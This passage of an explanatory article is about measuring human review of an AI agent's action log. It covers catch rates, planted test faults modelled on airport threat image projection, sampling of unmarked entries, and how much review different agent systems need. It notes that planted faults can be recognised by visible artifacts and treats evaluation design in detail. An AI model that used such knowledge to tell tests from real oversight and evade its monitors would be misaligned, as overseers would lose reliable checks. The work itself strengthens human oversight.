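Confidence is no better. With the linked checklist, people were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones.

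### Four measures that work together

| Measure | What it counts | How it misleads on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of real faults that the reviewer finds | Someone who refuses everything scores 100% |
| Wrongful refusals | Share of sound actions that the reviewer refuses | Someone who approves everything scores 0% |
| Time to detection | Time from the fault to the reviewer's response | Missed faults have no time and drop out of the average |
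| Review effort | Minutes of review per entry or per fault found | Someone who doesn't read needs the fewest minutes per entry |

If a reviewer finds three faults after one, two and four minutes and misses two others, the average time for the faults found is 2.3 minutes. The median for all five faults, counting each miss as longer than any recorded time, is four minutes, which is a fairer summary.

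The most important measure is whether the reviewer responds before the harm. In the invoice log, the agent picked the wrong Hartley at 09:14:16 and sent the emails 12 seconds later. A firm should count catches made before the harm separately from those made after it.

All of these measures except effort require someone to know which entries are faulty, and a second reviewer's opinion is an unreliable way to establish that. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians judged how urgently patients monitored at home needed attention. When they graded 20 of their own cases again, they matched their first judgments 76% of the time on average. Two clinicians grading the same case agreed 60% of the time. Some of these cases may have had no single right answer, but the same is true of many entries in an agent's log.

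Planted faults avoid this problem. The firm inserts a harmless fault into the review stream, so it knows the right response.

### Threats projected into real luggage

Many airports already do this with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the screen immediately shows whether the software added one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, because the bag could also contain a real threat. Airports typically add these images to 1–4% of bags.

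In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage.

Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. On average, screeners found the hidden item 79% of the time. The researchers' model implies that a screener with that rate would find it about 85% of the time if they scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats.

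However, screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the items in covert tests, so a score of 90% on planted threats doesn't mean a screener catches 90% of real ones. The score is more useful for comparing screeners or following the same screeners over time.

The airport's data also had no usable false-alarm rate, because the system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A screener who rejected more bags could therefore have scored higher without recognising threats any better. A firm can guard against this by also planting fault-free entries that look suspicious and counting how many of them reviewers reject.

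### Whether planting faults raises attention

QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists "enhanced motivation and vigilance" among the benefits of TIP. QinetiQ creates and manages the threat images used in Britain, so this is a supplier's claim.

There are good reasons to think planted threats could help screeners catch real ones. They make targets less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Screeners also get regular feedback, which helped people in the clock experiments.

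The earlier model of a reviewer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Planting enough faults to raise their share from 0.1% to 3% lowers the evidence the reviewer demands, *k*, from 999 to 32 and raises the catch rate from 21% to 63%. The reviewer also questions more of the sound entries, about 0.4% instead of 0.007%, or roughly 40 in a daily log of 10,000 entries.

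The gain would extend to real faults only if reviewers couldn't tell them from planted ones. It would also probably disappear if the firm stopped planting faults, so a catch rate measured during a one-month trial may not hold afterward.

Direct evidence is limited. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. Their study also had no comparison group that worked without planted threats.

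### Sixteen out of twenty

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted faults, a catch rate of 80%. With so few faults, luck matters a great deal. One standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of planted faults and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

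| Planted | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

A reviewer whose true catch rate stays at 80% will catch 13 or fewer of 20 faults in about one month in twelve. In a team of twelve such reviewers, an average of one a month will seem to have got worse even though none has.

Buser and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared screeners. They needed about 100 planted threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted their data well, gives a reliability of only about 0.3 for 20 threats.

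They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 planted threats per screener, depending on the half-year. The number grew as more screeners approached a perfect score, which left fewer differences between them to measure. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

At this airport, 2.9% of scans contained a planted threat. At the same rate, the reviewer who gets 40 approval prompts a day would see slightly more than one planted fault a day. Collecting 20 would take about 17 working days, and collecting 100 about four months. Ten such reviewers together would reach 100 in less than two weeks. Those 100 results would be enough to estimate roughly how well the team and its display are working, but not to judge any one reviewer.

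### Realism, safety and trust

Planted threats sometimes look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine scans based on 600 real projections. About one projection in six had a visible defect. Threats were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, but seeming to pass through a solid object had no measurable effect on detection.

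The odd angles inflated scores only slightly. The researchers estimate that without them, the airport's miss rate for planted threats would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. They suggest projecting threats into moderately complex bags, where the defects are less common.

In a log, a planted fault has to agree with the entries around it. If the firm changes one address in the invoice log but leaves the right one in later entries, the reviewer may notice the contradiction rather than the fault. The firm could make the fault more convincing by rerunning the agent with the fault in an isolated copy of the system and inserting the whole run, or by reusing a past fault with the names changed. Either way, the measured catch rate covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

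The planted fault must also be harmless. Approving a planted prompt should have no effect, and the software should reveal the fault as soon as the reviewer responds, before anyone acts on it. Planted entries need a hidden label so that the firm can keep them out of its business records and the detector's training data.

Reviewers may reasonably worry about how the firm will use their scores. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the monitoring. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise them based on their scores. A reviewer under that pressure has a reason to learn what planted faults look like, warn colleagues about them, or refuse anything doubtful.

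Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed faults to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A good reviewer who catches 80% of planted faults still misses one in five, so a single miss could justify a short break but is weak evidence that someone needs retraining.

### Random checks of unmarked entries

Planted faults can show how well people examine what they see, but the firm also needs to know how many real faults its detector fails to mark. It can estimate this by having someone read a random sample of the entries that the display ranked low or left unmarked, without letting the reader see their rank.

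Suppose a sample of 300 unmarked entries contains no fault. If the true share of faulty entries is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If a random sample of about 300 entries contains no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding none. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this bound. With a bound of 1%, a log of 10,000 entries could still contain up to 100 faults.

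A clean sample is consistent with one missed fault a day, as in the running example, but also with about 98. If 98 were missed, the detector would be catching only about 8% of all faults instead of 90%.

Reading 300 entries at 20 seconds each takes 100 minutes. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean entries, which take nearly 17 hours to read. A firm could spread the work out by reading 15 entries a day, which takes five minutes. It would reach 300 entries in 20 working days and 3,000 in 200, although it might have changed the agent or the detector before the 200 days were over.

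The calculation also assumes that the person checking the sample recognises every fault. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 2%. Sampled entries therefore need a more thorough check than the 20 seconds allows, and the firm can plant faults among them to measure what share the checker catches.

Even one fault in the 300 would be a reason to investigate. It would suggest about 33 missed faults a day instead of one. If the detector were working as expected, a sample of that size would contain a fault only about 3% of the time.

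A sample drawn evenly from the whole log can miss a problem confined to one kind of entry. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 entries are payments to the supplier from the ranking example, whose payments are wrong 2% of the time. A sample of 300 entries would include only one or two of these payments. If the firm instead checked 150 of them over several days, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Setting a minimum sample for each kind of consequential action makes such faults more likely to be found.

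### How much review an agent needs

Review effort depends on the agent as well as the display. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much review 16 agent systems would need on 750 clinical audits. The question in one kind of audit was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers below a chosen level of confidence would go to a human reviewer, and the rest would stand. Write *c* for the share of answers that stand without review, *a* for the share of those that are correct, and *h* for the chance that a reviewer gets a case right. The reliability of the agent and reviewer together is then

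*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

The researchers set each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified at a target of 76% only if its 95% lower bound was at least 76%, so an estimate just above the target was not enough.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half of cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% |
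| Accuracy of the answers left to stand | about 78% | about 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The other figures determine the accuracy of the answers accepted without review. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes.

However, no person reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, which may be optimistic. The clinicians in *From Days to Minutes* agreed with their own earlier verdicts only 76% of the time, although their task was different and agreement is not the same as accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues also acknowledge that the cases agents send for review may be harder than average. If accuracy falls as reviewers handle more cases, GPT-5.4 would lose more than Sonnet 5.

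The gap between the two systems also depends partly on which confidence levels each one uses. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate on the first half of cases, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because the nearest threshold Qwen could use sent far more cases to review than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

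A low review rate can also be a sign of too little checking. GLM-5.2 would have sent only 10.9% of cases to a reviewer, with an estimated reliability of 76.2%. The lower bound of that estimate was 72.5%, which was too low for the model to qualify.

### Breaks and rotation

The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed positions at the checkpoint about every 20 minutes. Because vigilance starts to decline early in a turn, 20-minute turns limit the decline but don't prevent it.

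Breaks take time away from review. With a five-minute break after every 20 minutes, the reviewer who could check 72 alerts a day would get through about 57. To catch as many faults as before, they would have to recognise a quarter more of the faults they look at, for example 75% instead of 60%.

Rotating reviewers to other useful work avoids idle time, but the firm then has to train more people to review. The benefit is also less certain for someone reading a log at their own pace than for someone watching a live feed. Rest can't fix every problem, since most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command even early in their sessions.

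### Judging first and giving a reason

Another approach makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed results from 199 people who were shown pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about its confidence. Others saw the suggestion only after recording their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions. Another group had no AI.

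| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs that forced people to think helped them catch the AI's mistakes, but on questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly, so the study provides no evidence that recording a judgement first works better than waiting.

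Overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was right, people with cognitive forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. These percentages are rough estimates from rounded averages, and the gap could be chance. If the gap is real, cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI's mistakes are rare, even though it helped people catch more of them. It could still be worthwhile where a missed fault does far more harm than a wrongful refusal.

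Sessions lasted about 15 minutes on average, and a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effect would persist over a long day of mostly correct requests.

An approval prompt is a kind of advice, because it shows what the agent proposes to do. For an independent judgement on the invoice emails, the reviewer would have to answer "Which address belongs to Hartley & Sons?" before seeing the agent's choice. This takes longer than clicking "allow", and someone must decide which question to ask. A simple 30-second delay would add 20 minutes a day for the reviewer with 40 prompts.

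Mitchell and colleagues also propose asking reviewers, at high-stakes moments, questions such as what assumption an approval depends on. Their paper reports no trial of this. Reviewers who must give a reason could soon be typing "looks fine" each time out of habit. A reason that cites evidence is easier to check. If a reviewer writes that all 23 addresses came from the customer list, the software can compare that with the log and find that only 22 did. The firm would still need to plant faults to learn whether writing reasons helps reviewers catch more of them or only takes up time.

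### A fair test of a new display

A firm comparing a new display with its existing log should include the same facts in both. If only the new display includes file histories, for instance, the result could reflect the extra information rather than the layout. The firm should assign reviewers to one version at random, or have each reviewer use both versions in random order on different logs.

The log should be about as long as usual and contain faults at about the usual rate, which in the running example is 10 faults in 10,000 entries per day. Each fault counts whether or not the reviewer reaches it, because the display is partly meant to help people reach the right entries.

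The test needs about 170 faults per version, or 17 days of review with each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%. This is a minimum because the calculation treats faults as independent trials, when one careless reviewer can miss many of them.

Some of the faults must be ones the detector misses. It usually catches 90%, which would leave only about 17 missed faults per version, too few to show whether reviewers neglect unmarked entries. If the firm chose the faults so that the detector missed three in ten, it would have 51 per version. That is about enough to detect a drop as large as the mammogram readers showed for unmarked cancers (from 46% to 21%).

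The firm must then correct for the unusual mix. If reviewers caught 70% of the marked faults and 20% of the unmarked ones, their catch rate would be 55% in a test where 70% of the faults were marked, but 65% with the usual mix, where the detector marks 90%. Before the test, reviewers should also use the display with the usual mix for long enough to trust it about as much as they would in ordinary work.

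Sessions should last a full working day, and the test should run for several weeks, because habituation in the app-store study built up over three weeks. Faults should appear at random times. Otherwise, the catch rate could fall late in the day just because the later faults were harder.

The firm should report separate catch rates for marked and unmarked faults, along with wrongful refusals, time to detection and minutes of review. Before the test starts, it should also decide how large a drop in the catch rate for unmarked faults it would accept in exchange for a higher overall catch rate. If it waits until it has seen the results, it can easily find a reason to keep a display it has already paid for.
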